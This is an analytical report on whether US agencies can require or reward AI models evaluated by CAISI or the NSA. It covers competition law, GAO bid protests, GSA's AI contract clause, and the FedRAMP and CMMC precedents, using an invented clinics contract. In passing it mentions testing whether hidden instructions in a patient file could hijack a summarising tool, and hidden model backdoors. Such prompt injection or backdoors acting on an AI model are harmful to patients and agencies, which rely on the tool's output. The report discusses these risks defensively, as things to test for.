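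This argument is persuasive for cyber risk, but much less so for the clinics' main worry, whether the summaries are correct. Doctors would still need to compare a sample of summaries with the original records, because a central test of hacking ability doesn't measure their accuracy. A sensible agency would therefore rely on the central assessment for only part of its decision. Access to CAISI's help may even weaken the case for rewarding developers that volunteer. As Tillipman points out, the government can assess a model whether or not its developer takes part, so an agency might ask for a test of the model it is about to buy.

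Tillipman wrote three weeks after the president signed the order and gave no example of a solicitation that already rewarded participation. Her argument was a forecast based on how agencies usually behave.

### Legal limits on restrictive conditions

The main legal obstacle to a minimum condition is the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. It normally requires a civilian agency to seek full and open competition, and lets the agency restrict competition only as far as its needs require or the law authorises. The military has parallel rules. The clinics agency would have to explain why a record summariser needs a model that CAISI has tested for dangerous capabilities. That would be easier to explain if the tool could write and run code on the clinics' network.

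The Code has stricter rules for a "qualification requirement", which means testing or another demonstration of quality that a bidder must complete before the award. A demand for an evaluated model seems to fit this definition. If it does, the agency must first justify the requirement in writing and estimate what the testing will cost. It must also:

- give potential bidders, on request, everything that they or their products must satisfy;
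- offer them a prompt opportunity to qualify, normally at their own expense;
- tell anyone who fails the specific reasons.

The current programmes fit these duties badly. The NSA's threshold is classified, so the purchasing agency cannot give it to bidders, and a developer has no right to a CAISI test, let alone a prompt one. The law also lets an unlisted bidder compete if it can show that it meets the standard or will do so before the award, but Dogwood could hardly show this without having seen the standard. The head of the purchasing office can waive most of the duties for up to two years if specifying the standard would be unreasonable, but the agency must still justify the requirement in writing.

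Giving bidders points for an evaluation probably avoids these rules, because a bidder can win without one. An agency that can only weakly justify a requirement therefore has a reason to keep awarding points instead. This is a better argument against Tillipman's predicted progression than any general doubt about whether agencies like mandates.

The preference for commercial products creates a further difficulty. Most AI tools are commercial products, which Congress wants agencies to buy on roughly the terms that private customers get. As far as practicable, a contract for a commercial product may contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match standard commercial practice. Purchasing rules must also, where practicable, let a seller's own quality assurance replace government testing before delivery.

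A contracting officer acting alone would therefore struggle to justify a clause requiring evaluated models. The president could remove much of that difficulty with a single order. Private buyers could do the same without meaning to. If banks and hospitals routinely asked their suppliers for evaluated models, an agency could say that its clause merely followed commercial practice.

Some purchases don't require open competition. An agency may limit the number of bidders if disclosing its needs would compromise national security, and it may buy from a single supplier if no other can meet those needs. An intelligence agency buying a model for secret work could therefore require an evaluation much more easily than the clinics could.

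### What a bid protest can reach

A bidder that considers a condition unfair can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress. GAO's *Insight Technology Solutions, Inc* (2022) is a useful guide to how GAO might treat a demand for an evaluation. The immigration agency ICE wanted a company to run a call centre for its student and exchange visitor programme. It first required bidders to hold level 1 of CMMI, a rating of how well an organisation manages its processes, but raised the requirement to level 3 twelve days before the final deadline. Of the 38 firms that had asked to take part, 14 had said they held level 3.

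GAO asked whether requiring level 3 was reasonably necessary for ICE's needs, and accepted that it was. ICE had explained that the work kept changing and that companies at this level were better at finding and fixing problems in their processes, and Insight did not seriously dispute this. Insight also pointed out that ICE had asked for only level 1 in similar contracts, but this didn't change the outcome because GAO judges each purchase separately.

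GAO did agree with Insight about timing. ICE wanted proof of level 3 with the bid but could not explain why it needed the certificate before work began. GAO recommended that ICE accept the certificate at the award or at the start of performance. If GAO treated evaluations the same way, Birch could bid with an unevaluated model and switch to an evaluated one before the award. The ruling would not help a developer still waiting for a test at the award.

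Agencies can ask for proof earlier if they have a specific reason. In *KPaul Properties, LLC*, a 2021 GAO decision, the buyer wanted resellers of computer equipment to hold a certification when they submitted their bids, because some of the equipment might already have passed through a bidder's supply chain by then. GAO accepted this reason. An agency worried about hidden backdoors in a model could make a similar argument.

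Bidders can protest scoring rules as well as exclusions. SmallGovCon's *GAO Finds CIO-SP4 Unduly Restrictive; Recommends Amendment* describes a large competition in which bidders calculated their own scores. One company objected to a limit on how much of a larger partner's experience certain joint ventures could count, and GAO recommended that the agency amend the solicitation or revise its criteria. Birch could therefore challenge the five points themselves.

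Protesters seldom win a formal ruling. Of the 380 protests that GAO decided on the merits in fiscal 2025, it upheld 53, or 14 per cent, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). But the "effectiveness rate", which also counts cases where the agency gave way voluntarily, was 52 per cent, so protests are a more serious threat than the first figure suggests. Protesting may have become riskier, however, because the 2026 defence authorisation act included a "loser pays" provision, which would impose financial penalties on some unsuccessful protesters, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025).

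A classified benchmark is harder to challenge. Tillipman thinks vendors may be able to protest the visible terms of a solicitation, the scoring and the exclusions, but not necessarily the benchmark those terms rely on. The NSA's decision to designate a model is not a purchasing decision, and the June order gives nobody an enforceable right to see the assessment. Birch could probably make the clinics agency explain why it values the NSA's test, but would have much more trouble making the NSA explain whether the test works.

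The secrecy could also hurt the agency. GAO checks that the reasons for a restrictive condition are rational and can withstand logical scrutiny, and an official who has never seen the benchmark may struggle to explain what the agency gains from five points. The official's best reply is probably that the NSA knows far more about cyber risk than a clinics agency does. That might be enough, since GAO accepted fairly general reasons from ICE, but in that case anyone could look up what the rating's levels were.

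### An evaluation with no published result

An agency may learn little about a model by demanding an evaluation, even if the demand is lawful. A credential is normally informative because some applicants fail to get it, but CAISI sets no pass mark and publishes few of its findings.

Tillipman replies that going through the government's evaluation is itself a credential. A developer can say that its model took part, and an agency can cite this when it defends its choice. This is a believable account of how officials behave. If the clinics' tool later caused a breach, the officer would be glad to have the evaluation on file. Participation is also somewhat informative, because evaluators had a chance to find serious problems and report them to the developer. But the buyer can't tell whether they found any, or whether the developer fixed them, so the evaluation does more to protect the officer's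 reputation than to protect patients.

The agency also has to confirm that the evaluation took place. Without a public list of tested models, an officer may have to rely on the bidder's word. A federal agency could ask CAISI privately, using the memorandum with the General Services Administration as a channel, but a private hospital has no such arrangement. The credential is therefore likely to be more useful inside the government than outside it.

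The lists of qualified products already used in federal purchasing are a more informative precedent. Under the rules in *FAR Overhaul*, the agency gives the list or the requirements to anyone who asks. Sellers may advertise that their products are listed, but may not suggest that the government endorses them. The agency must also re-examine a product if the manufacturer changes it enough to cast doubt on the earlier result, which could happen several times a year for an AI model.

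Tillipman's proposal would move frontier testing in this direction. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside assessors would test models under it, and the NSA would contribute what it knows about threats in a confidential annex. The test questions would stay secret so that developers couldn't prepare their models for them. CAISI would need money and statutory backing that it now lacks. If Congress provided both, the clinics agency could name a standard in its solicitation, and Dogwood could find out what the standard required.

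## What government purchasing terms now require

None of the main purchasing rules in the United States, Britain or the European Union obliges a public buyer to choose a model that a government has evaluated. Many of them do involve testing, though, and contracts use words like "evaluation" and "assessment" so loosely that an official could easily think otherwise. A purchasing rule can make four quite different demands:

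- the developer must have taken part in a government evaluation;
- the vendor must let the buying agency test the model;
- the vendor must hand over the results of its own tests;
- the agency must test the model before using it.

Current federal rules contain every demand on the list except participation. In the invented competition, only a demand for participation would exclude Dogwood, whose excellent summarising tool runs on an unevaluated model. Dogwood could meet the other demands by opening its system to the clinics agency's testers, handing over its own results, and letting the agency try the tool on old records.

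### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies spend and manage, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, contains the firmest testing requirement. Agencies must test a "high-impact" system before deploying it. Broadly, a system is high-impact if decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety rest mainly on its output. An agency that can't inspect the model itself must test it another way, such as by querying the system and studying its answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

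The clinics agency would have this duty if its doctors based treatment on the summaries, but it might not if the summaries only helped staff find the right page of a file. Either way, the agency would be testing the tool on the agency's own task, and a model that CAISI had never examined could do very well on that test.

The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test what bidders offer where practicable and calls for contract terms that let agencies keep monitoring a system after the award. OMB wrote both memoranda before the commerce secretary re-established the government's testing institute as CAISI, and neither makes the institute's tests a condition of purchase.

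Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, comes closest to a condition on the model itself. It requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, which generate text) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04, explained in December 2025 how agencies should check this. They rely mainly on vendor documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which is the developer's summary of what the model does and how it performs. An agency that wants more can ask about the vendor's own bias tests, but no public laboratory has to confirm any of the vendor's information.

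The unbiased-AI order is therefore a useful precedent. It shows that a president can make a property of the model a condition of federal sales without a new statute, and that the government can still accept the vendor's paperwork as proof.

The Department of Energy issued an acquisition letter that put one of the president's AI orders into a contract clause before the General Services Administration (GSA) had finished its own text. Another department could probably write a clause for a future order on evaluated models without waiting for GSA. Executive Order 14409 provides little basis for such a clause because it does not tell agencies to prefer evaluated models.

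### The General Services Administration's clause

The most detailed federal terms are in GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA drafted it under OMB's buying memorandum, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation at the end of September 2026 by adding it to memorandum RGO-2026-01. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), an earlier version of that memorandum, lets GSA's contracting officers use new text immediately and requires them to use it from its effective date, which for the AI clause was 19 October. It also keeps a deviation in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and gives officers discretion over contracts already signed. The memorandum binds GSA's own buyers, but other agencies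 do much of their buying through GSA's government-wide contracts, and the law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA intended the clause for these contracts.

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, a document tool or a similar product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a later Wiley alert, explains that the clause is not part of the contract if only the contractor's internal systems use the LLM. The clause would cover the clinics' tool because it summarizes patient records. A contractor that used a chatbot to tidy its own invoices would not normally have to comply.

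#### The right to test and the right to suspend

Under the clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It may assess bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentator's reading of the clause for private buyers, says the right appears in paragraph (j) and covers the system as deployed and configured for its users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for these assessments.

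The evaluations that CAISI and its British counterpart publish often cover a version of a model with reduced safeguards. Testing the deployed system avoids this weakness, because an agency using paragraph (j) would test the clinics' tool with its filters, instructions and connection to the records in place. Wiley reports that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor couldn't rely on click-through terms that forbid benchmarking.

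However, agencies have the right to run benchmarks but no duty to do so, and a vendor doesn't need a government evaluation to win the contract.

The government's right to test has more force because it can also suspend use of a model. GSA's first two drafts let it suspend use until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause lets it do so "at any time". An agency could therefore run a benchmark after the award and immediately stop using the model if it disliked the score, in effect applying a pass mark that was never in the solicitation. The government may test for any factor it chooses, so nothing in the wording Will quotes prevents it from using a cyber benchmark of the kind CAISI runs.

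The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), did not require the government to disclose its benchmarks, data or methods, so a suspension could have taken away a vendor's users because of a test the vendor had never seen. A bid protest would be little help, since protests concern solicitations and awards, and a suspension happens during the contract. This combination of an open-ended test and an unconditional suspension is the part of the GSA clause most likely to turn government testing into a de facto requirement.

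NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on national security, has a provision on terminating contracts, which is a stronger step than suspending a model. A power to terminate does not by itself require an agency to buy a model that has been evaluated.

#### Notice of harmful changes

The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the output more biased, weakens the guardrails, or reduces performance or truthfulness. According to Zava, the notice must also describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the negative effects it found. The notice is one way the agency receives the contractor's own test results.

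The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out, so doctors could have been reading worse summaries for some time before anyone told the agency. And if a new version were much better at breaking into computer networks but had its guardrails intact, the contractor wouldn't have to report it under this term, although CAISI looks for that kind of change.

Another term might allow the government to test a new version before it replaces the old one. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both versions for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava doesn't read "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee of access, and adds that a buyer without its own test suite gains nothing from this period. Zava still recommends that companies ask for similar terms when they renew their own contracts,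 though few have GSA's bargaining power. If many did so, private buyers would have better rights to test models, but still no reason to insist on a government evaluation.

### How the drafts changed

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft just after the government's public break with Anthropic. One term, which would have barred the AI system from refusing a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies, reads like a response to that dispute. After companies objected, GSA extended the comment period and dropped its plan to put the clause into its contracts that spring.

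The second draft appeared in June. GSA said in its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it was still deciding between a deviation and formal rulemaking. The three versions differ considerably on who has to do what.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems that the contractor provides or uses under the contract | LLMs that process government data | LLM products that the government buys and that handle its data |
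| Foreign models | Only American AI systems | No core components from entities under an adversary government's control | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors need not pass them on for fully open models and open-source components |
| Other companies' models | The contractor answers for its providers' compliance | Due diligence over developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
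| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing a failed system | The vendor pays reasonable costs if it broke the unbiased-AI principles | Capped | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |

GSA conceded most of these points to the vendors. According to Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, industry objected to the March draft's breadth, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence it gave the government, among other terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft protects trade secrets in the documents vendors hand over, and requires written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause. On suspension,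 however, the final clause is harsher than either draft.

GSA had received more than 75 comments on the June draft by August. Commenters mainly disagreed over which company in the supply chain should be responsible for meeting the requirements. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider to standards for models it doesn't control. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. BSA, a software industry association, wanted to limit the clause to LLM developers because companies that only provide an LLM service probably couldn't comply.

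Nvidia, which publishes open models, argued nearly the opposite. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer that publishes its weights may never see government data and may not know that an agency is using its model.

Palantir's argument is strong for terms that promise how a model will behave, because a company that didn't train the model can hardly guarantee its neutrality. The argument is much weaker for testing, because a platform provider can open its system to the government's benchmarks even if it doesn't understand how the developer trained the model. GSA seems to have accepted part of both arguments. It kept the testing right, limited flow-down to companies that handle the data, and asked the prime contractor for best efforts.

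Companies also warned that they might look for government contracts outside GSA, which limits how far GSA can go on its own. If an agency made evaluation a minimum condition, good vendors might instead sell to other departments through contracts without that condition.

#### The retreat from "unbiased AI"

The scholars and advocates who commented were more concerned with what the government would test for. The March draft copied the unbiased-AI principles almost in full. The final clause mostly drops them and calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Tillipman, the procurement scholar, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in a contract.

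Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was still uneasy about assessments for "unsolicited ideological content". She thought testing for bias was reasonable, but said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials might use it to reject a vendor whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text was less open to political misuse, but warned that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

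Their concern applies to any future evaluation requirement. A vendor can prepare for a test of whether a model completes a simulated 32-step network attack, because the result is a clear pass or fail, but there is no agreed measure of unsolicited ideology. If officials used the same open-ended power for both kinds of evaluation, vendors would have good reason to distrust the technical tests too.

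The clause still requires contractors to provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased-AI principles. The condition began in July 2025 as a rule about which models agencies may buy, and about fifteen months later it has reached GSA's contracts mainly as a duty for vendors to explain their own tests. Tillipman's prediction that assurance frameworks become requirements has to account for this case, in which a requirement became weaker as officials tried to write it into a contract.

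### Open-weight models

GSA's final clause distinguishes fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the corresponding training code and data. It also has a category for open-source components that anyone may study, change and redistribute.

Contractors don't have to pass the clause's terms on origin, ownership and foreign control down the supply chain for fully open models or open-source components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, so a contractor that wants to use one may have to get assurances about ownership and control from a developer with which it has no contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had warned GSA that flow-down duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The final clause eases the problem by not treating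 a developer that never handles government data as a subcontractor.

The foreign-control terms are about who could influence a model, and a model can satisfy them without any test. Holland & Knight (2026) summarise the June version: entities subject to the direction, influence or control of an adversary government could not develop or operate the core model, though incidental foreign components were acceptable if they brought no security risk. (Separate bans on Chinese models go further.)

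These terms make it hard for federal buyers to rely on published evaluations. CAISI's recent public assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, which are probably the models most likely to be excluded from federal contracts by the foreign-control terms. An agency that required a published CAISI report would therefore mostly be choosing among models it probably couldn't buy. White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change as the technology advances. Requiring a model to have gone through the White House's framework would therefore exclude American open-weight models whose developers had not been invited to take part.

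### One term from the agency to the developer

Most agencies don't buy a model directly from its developer, so a contract term has to pass through several companies. The seven-day notice of harmful changes is a good example.

Suppose Birch wins the clinics' contract. Birch writes the summarising software and is also the integrator, the company that assembles the parts into a working product. It rents computing from a cloud host, which runs a closed model under licence from a developer.

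The agency's contract binds Birch directly. If Birch finds that a new version of the model leaves allergies out of the summaries, it has seven days to tell the contracting officer. Birch remains responsible to the agency for complying with the clause, whatever other companies in the supply chain do.

Birch then has to pass the clause to the cloud host. Under the final text, a subcontractor is any supplier that provides goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The host processes patient records and operates the model, so it is a subcontractor. To show that it has met this requirement, Birch can provide the flow-down term, an attestation from the host and records of its own checks. A false attestation could bring liability. Birch must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it.

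Whether the notice duty applies to the developer depends on where the model runs. If the host sent each record to the developer's servers, the developer would be handling government data and the clause would apply to it. In Birch's case, the host runs the model on its own machines and the developer never sees a record, so the developer falls outside the definition and only the host has the duty. The developer could release an update with weaker guardrails without owing Birch or the agency any notice under the clause, and they would have to rely on the host to notice the change.

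Notice can be slow to arrive even when every company passes it on. If each company copied the seven-day term and used all seven days, a developer's discovery would reach the host after one week, Birch after two and the agency after three. A careful integrator would ask its suppliers to report within two or three days instead.

The clause has a special rule for a model's retirement, because the integrator seldom controls the date. If an outside provider is withdrawing the model, the contractor must notify the government within five business days of hearing about it, and make best efforts to offer the successor as soon as it is available. Zava gives a real example, in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used all five business days would have told its agency by 7 October,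 leaving 54 days, enough for a 30-day comparison with the replacement if the agency had its test cases ready.

If GSA replaced the notice duty with a duty to use an evaluated model, compliance would generally require the developer's cooperation when the model is closed. But the final clause's duties follow the data, and in Birch's chain they stop before reaching the developer. The June draft would have suited this purpose better because it assigned duties by role. Venable (2026) explains that the draft required contractors to oversee LLM developers, as well as operators, integrators and service providers, through flow-down terms or attestations.

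GSA narrowed the clause to protect companies that never see government data, but this also made the clause less effective for requiring participation in government testing. GSA could still encourage participation by asking Birch for evidence about the model and leaving Birch to obtain it. Birch could then tell the host that it needed an evaluated model. Because the host serves many federal customers, it might have more influence over the developer than any one of them.

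### GSA's agreement with CAISI

GSA's March memorandum with CAISI, an agreement between two government offices, supports testing on the USAi trial platform. It doesn't require vendors to submit models or prevent agencies from buying models that CAISI hasn't tested.

CAISI can help agencies use their right to test. The clause lets an agency run benchmarks, and CAISI has the specialists to write them. For example, CAISI could help the clinics agency check whether hidden instructions in a patient's file could hijack the summarising tool.

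The public has seen little of what the agreement has produced, and CAISI's recent published reports don't focus on the American models that USAi offers. Testing inside the government may be further along than the public record shows.

GSA's USAi platform could in effect make CAISI testing a requirement. If GSA offered a model there only after CAISI had tested it, agencies using the platform would get evaluated models even if no purchasing terms required evaluation. Developers that wanted federal customers would then have a strong reason to cooperate, and those that declined would have no solicitation to protest.

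### Britain, the European Union and the American states

The AI Security Institute's findings have no legal consequence under British purchasing law. Under the Procurement Act 2023, an authority may set conditions for taking part in a competition only if they are a proportionate way of checking that suppliers can perform the contract. The government's procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017, deals with disclosure, suggesting questions that authorities can ask suppliers about whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. A ministry could read the institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview and still lawfully buy a model the institute had never tested.

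The European Union has a general rule on test reports that a buyer could more easily adapt. Under its 2014 directive on public procurement, an authority may ask for a report or certificate from a conformity assessment body, an organisation accredited to test products, as proof that an offer meets the requirements. The authority must also accept reports from equivalent bodies. A bidder may use other evidence if it couldn't obtain a report in time through no fault of its own.

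These conditions would make it hard for a European hospital to require an evaluation by one named government institute. CAISI and the British institute are unlikely to seek European accreditation, and a developer waiting for either to choose its model could fairly say that the delay wasn't its fault. If Europe did create accredited testers for models, the same conditions would make a requirement fairer, because Dogwood could ask one of those testers for an evaluation and would have a remedy if the wait was too long.

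For AI in particular, the EU has model contract clauses that public buyers may adopt if they wish. A version revised in 2025 for high-risk systems has the supplier test the system before delivery. This puts the work on the vendor and does not bring in a public evaluator. (The EU's AI Act, which places duties on developers and users by statute, is a separate matter from purchasing terms.)

American states have also concentrated on disclosure and on agencies' own checks. In its 2024 purchasing guidelines, California tells bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and the state can ask them to complete a factsheet about it. Under a 2023 Connecticut law, a state agency must complete an impact assessment before using an AI system. The assessment is meant to catch unlawful discrimination, which CAISI does not test for.

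## Purchasing schemes that began as voluntary or advisory

Tillipman bases her forecast that agencies will come to require evaluated models on two older schemes, FedRAMP for cloud services and CMMC for defence contractors. Their histories support the forecast less strongly than her summary suggests. FedRAMP was compulsory for agencies from the start, and the Pentagon suspended the strictest part of CMMC about three weeks after her article came out. ENERGY STAR, the label on efficient computers and fridges, is a closer match for AI testing because it was always voluntary for manufacturers.

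### FedRAMP

A federal agency must check that a computer system is secure before putting government data on it. When agencies began renting computing from cloud providers, each ran its own check, so a provider with ten agency customers could face ten reviews. On 8 December 2011, the government's chief information officer sent his counterparts across the government a memorandum, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011), which introduced a shared review that every agency could reuse.

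The details have since changed, but the basic steps are similar. The government publishes a baseline of security controls, taken from NIST's catalogue. The provider hires an accredited private assessor, who tests the service against the baseline. Officials then review the resulting file, and if they accept it, the service goes on a public list. Other agencies can reuse the file, though each still signs its own authority to operate, the formal permission to use the service.

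VanRoekel wrote in the memorandum that agencies "shall" use FedRAMP whenever they authorised a cloud service, though Tillipman calls the memorandum guidance, which is a fair description of its legal form. Agencies also had to ensure that their contracts required providers to meet FedRAMP's security requirements. Services already in use had two years to comply from June 2012, when the programme began operating. Every April, an agency's chief information officer and chief financial officer had to list in writing any cloud service that could not meet the requirements and explain what they proposed to do about it. The main exemption was for a private cloud that an agency ran in a federal building for its own use.

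FedRAMP began with VanRoekel's orders to federal buyers. Cloud providers were free to stay out, but would lose their federal customers if they did. CAISI's programme began with agreements with developers, and nobody has given buyers any orders. FedRAMP is therefore good evidence that an instruction to agencies can change what suppliers do, but poor evidence that a voluntary test will turn into such an instruction, because the instruction came first.

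#### What Congress added

The FedRAMP Authorization Act became law on 23 December 2022, eleven years after VanRoekel's memorandum. It left the details to OMB but required its guidance to make agencies obtain a FedRAMP authorisation for covered services. OMB's director issued this guidance in July 2024. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) cancelled VanRoekel's memorandum and restated the duty, with exceptions for search engines, social media and some other services that pose little risk to federal information.

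The Act's main addition is a "presumption of adequacy". The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires an agency to presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP file is adequate for its own authorisation. The agency can ask for more if it has a demonstrable need, and it must record why if it finds the file wholly or substantially deficient. No evaluation of an AI model has this effect. The clinics agency from the earlier example could give a CAISI report on its chosen model as much or as little weight as it liked.

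The Act also expires on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment, when the relevant sections of the Code are removed (FedRAMP, 2022). MeriTalk (2026) put the deadline slightly earlier, at the end of the 2027 fiscal year, and reported that members of both parties were already working on a renewal. If Congress did not renew the Act in time, OMB could probably keep the requirement in force by memorandum, as it did for the first eleven years, because the Act leaves OMB's older powers over information security intact.

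#### Compliance, cost and delay

Many agencies broke the rule for years. In 2019 GAO found that 15 of the 24 largest agencies did not always use FedRAMP. One of them was using 90 unauthorised cloud services, and the other 14 were using 157 in total. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies still reported unauthorised services in late 2022. One of the nine was the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not properly monitored whether agencies complied.

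Agencies' use of FedRAMP authorisations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 1,478 in April 2023, so the programme evidently shaped the market despite weak enforcement. A cloud company that wants federal business has good reason to get authorised because it can't know in advance which agencies will overlook the rule.

Eight providers gave GAO estimates of what authorisation cost them from 2020 to 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totalled about $12.4 million. They aren't strictly comparable, because one provider counted only its assessor's fee of about $367,000, while a small business that reported $3 million also counted labour and new infrastructure. Agencies also had costs, which the Department of Veterans Affairs estimated at about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored.

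In the invented competition for the clinics' contract, the highest bid was $3.00 million. The cheapest authorisation in GAO's sample would have cost a tenth of that, and the most expensive more than the whole contract. A company that sells to twenty agencies can spread that cost across them, but a newcomer such as Dogwood, with one good product and no federal customers yet, would have to pay it all before earning anything.

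Delay was at least as serious a problem. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that a year earlier it had been "operating in crisis". Final authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Almost 90 services were waiting, and the plan for the year was to finish 50. FedRAMP had authorised little more than 350 services in 13 years. A provider without an agency sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it ever found one.

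Reviews of changes to approved services were slow too. The software association BSA complained in 2023 that reviewing a significant change took four to twelve months. An AI developer may replace its model faster than that, so the same kind of procedure for models would leave agencies using versions the developer had already retired. FedRAMP has since begun letting providers notify agencies of a significant change instead of asking permission. GSA's AI clause has a similar arrangement for harmful changes.

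The programme cleared its backlog in the 2025 fiscal year by moving nearly all its staff to the problem. It completed 144 authorisations that year and cut its final review to under 30 days. It also changed the purpose of that review. Reviewers used to try to eliminate risk themselves, but now they check that agencies have the information they need to judge it. The process is faster partly because reviewers do less, so an agency that uses the service has to consider the risk more carefully itself.

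By late November 2026, FedRAMP's public list had 557 services, and recent additions included the coding tool Cursor and an enterprise product from the AI search company Perplexity. (The programme now calls its own status "certification", while each agency still grants the authorisation to operate.) FedRAMP assesses how a service protects federal data. It doesn't measure whether an AI model can break into networks or whether it summarises a patient's allergies correctly, though a buyer who sees "FedRAMP" in a brochure could easily assume that it does. An AI product can therefore go through the government's best-known assurance scheme without anyone in government having evaluated its model.

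### CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon's history of it in the Federal Register (2024) begins with Executive Order 13556 of November 2010, which gave the government a single system for handling such information but did not mention certificates. Some years later, a defence contract clause required contractors to follow a NIST standard, SP 800-171, and they vouched for their own compliance.

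In 2019 the department announced CMMC to move away from this "self-attestation" model (Federal Register, 2024). Outside assessors would check contractors before they won work. The department published an interim rule in September 2020, and contractors objected, particularly to the cost to small firms. In November 2021 the department cut the security levels from five to three and let many companies keep assessing themselves. Tillipman says the contractors' objections slowed the scheme for years.

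The rule that put CMMC into contracts (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 10 November 2025, fifteen years after the order on controlled information and six years after CMMC was announced. In the first phase, most contractors still only had to assess themselves. The second phase, due a year later, would have required contractors that handle controlled information to be certified by outside assessors.

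#### The suspension of July 2026

The Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026, before it had begun, and announced a 60-day review in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Officials said the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside certifications from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that a new task force was to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures" in their place.

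Contractors must still follow the NIST standard. The department checks this through self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by government staff, so the defence industry has largely gone back to the system that CMMC was meant to replace.

The suspension appears to save companies less than the announcement suggested. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the expense comes from the security standard, which still applies, and a company that obeys it honestly saves only about $205,000, or 35 per cent.

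The scheme also had too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were about 100, while experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. Tens of thousands of companies would have needed a certificate, so many could have missed contracts simply because they couldn't get an appointment.

Contractors mostly welcomed the suspension. It was supported by the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in the 2025 fiscal year. The department's request for views drew over 1,100 responses, more than half of them in favour, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). These responses are weak evidence about security, since most came from those who pay for compliance.

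The strongest opposition came from the Cyber AB, the body that accredits the assessors. In *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC*, its chief executive, Travis, argued that nothing can replace outside verification and that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping outside assessment, but the department reached much the same view in 2019. In its July announcement, the department defended the suspension on grounds of cost and bureaucracy and did not argue that contractors' self-assessments had become more reliable.

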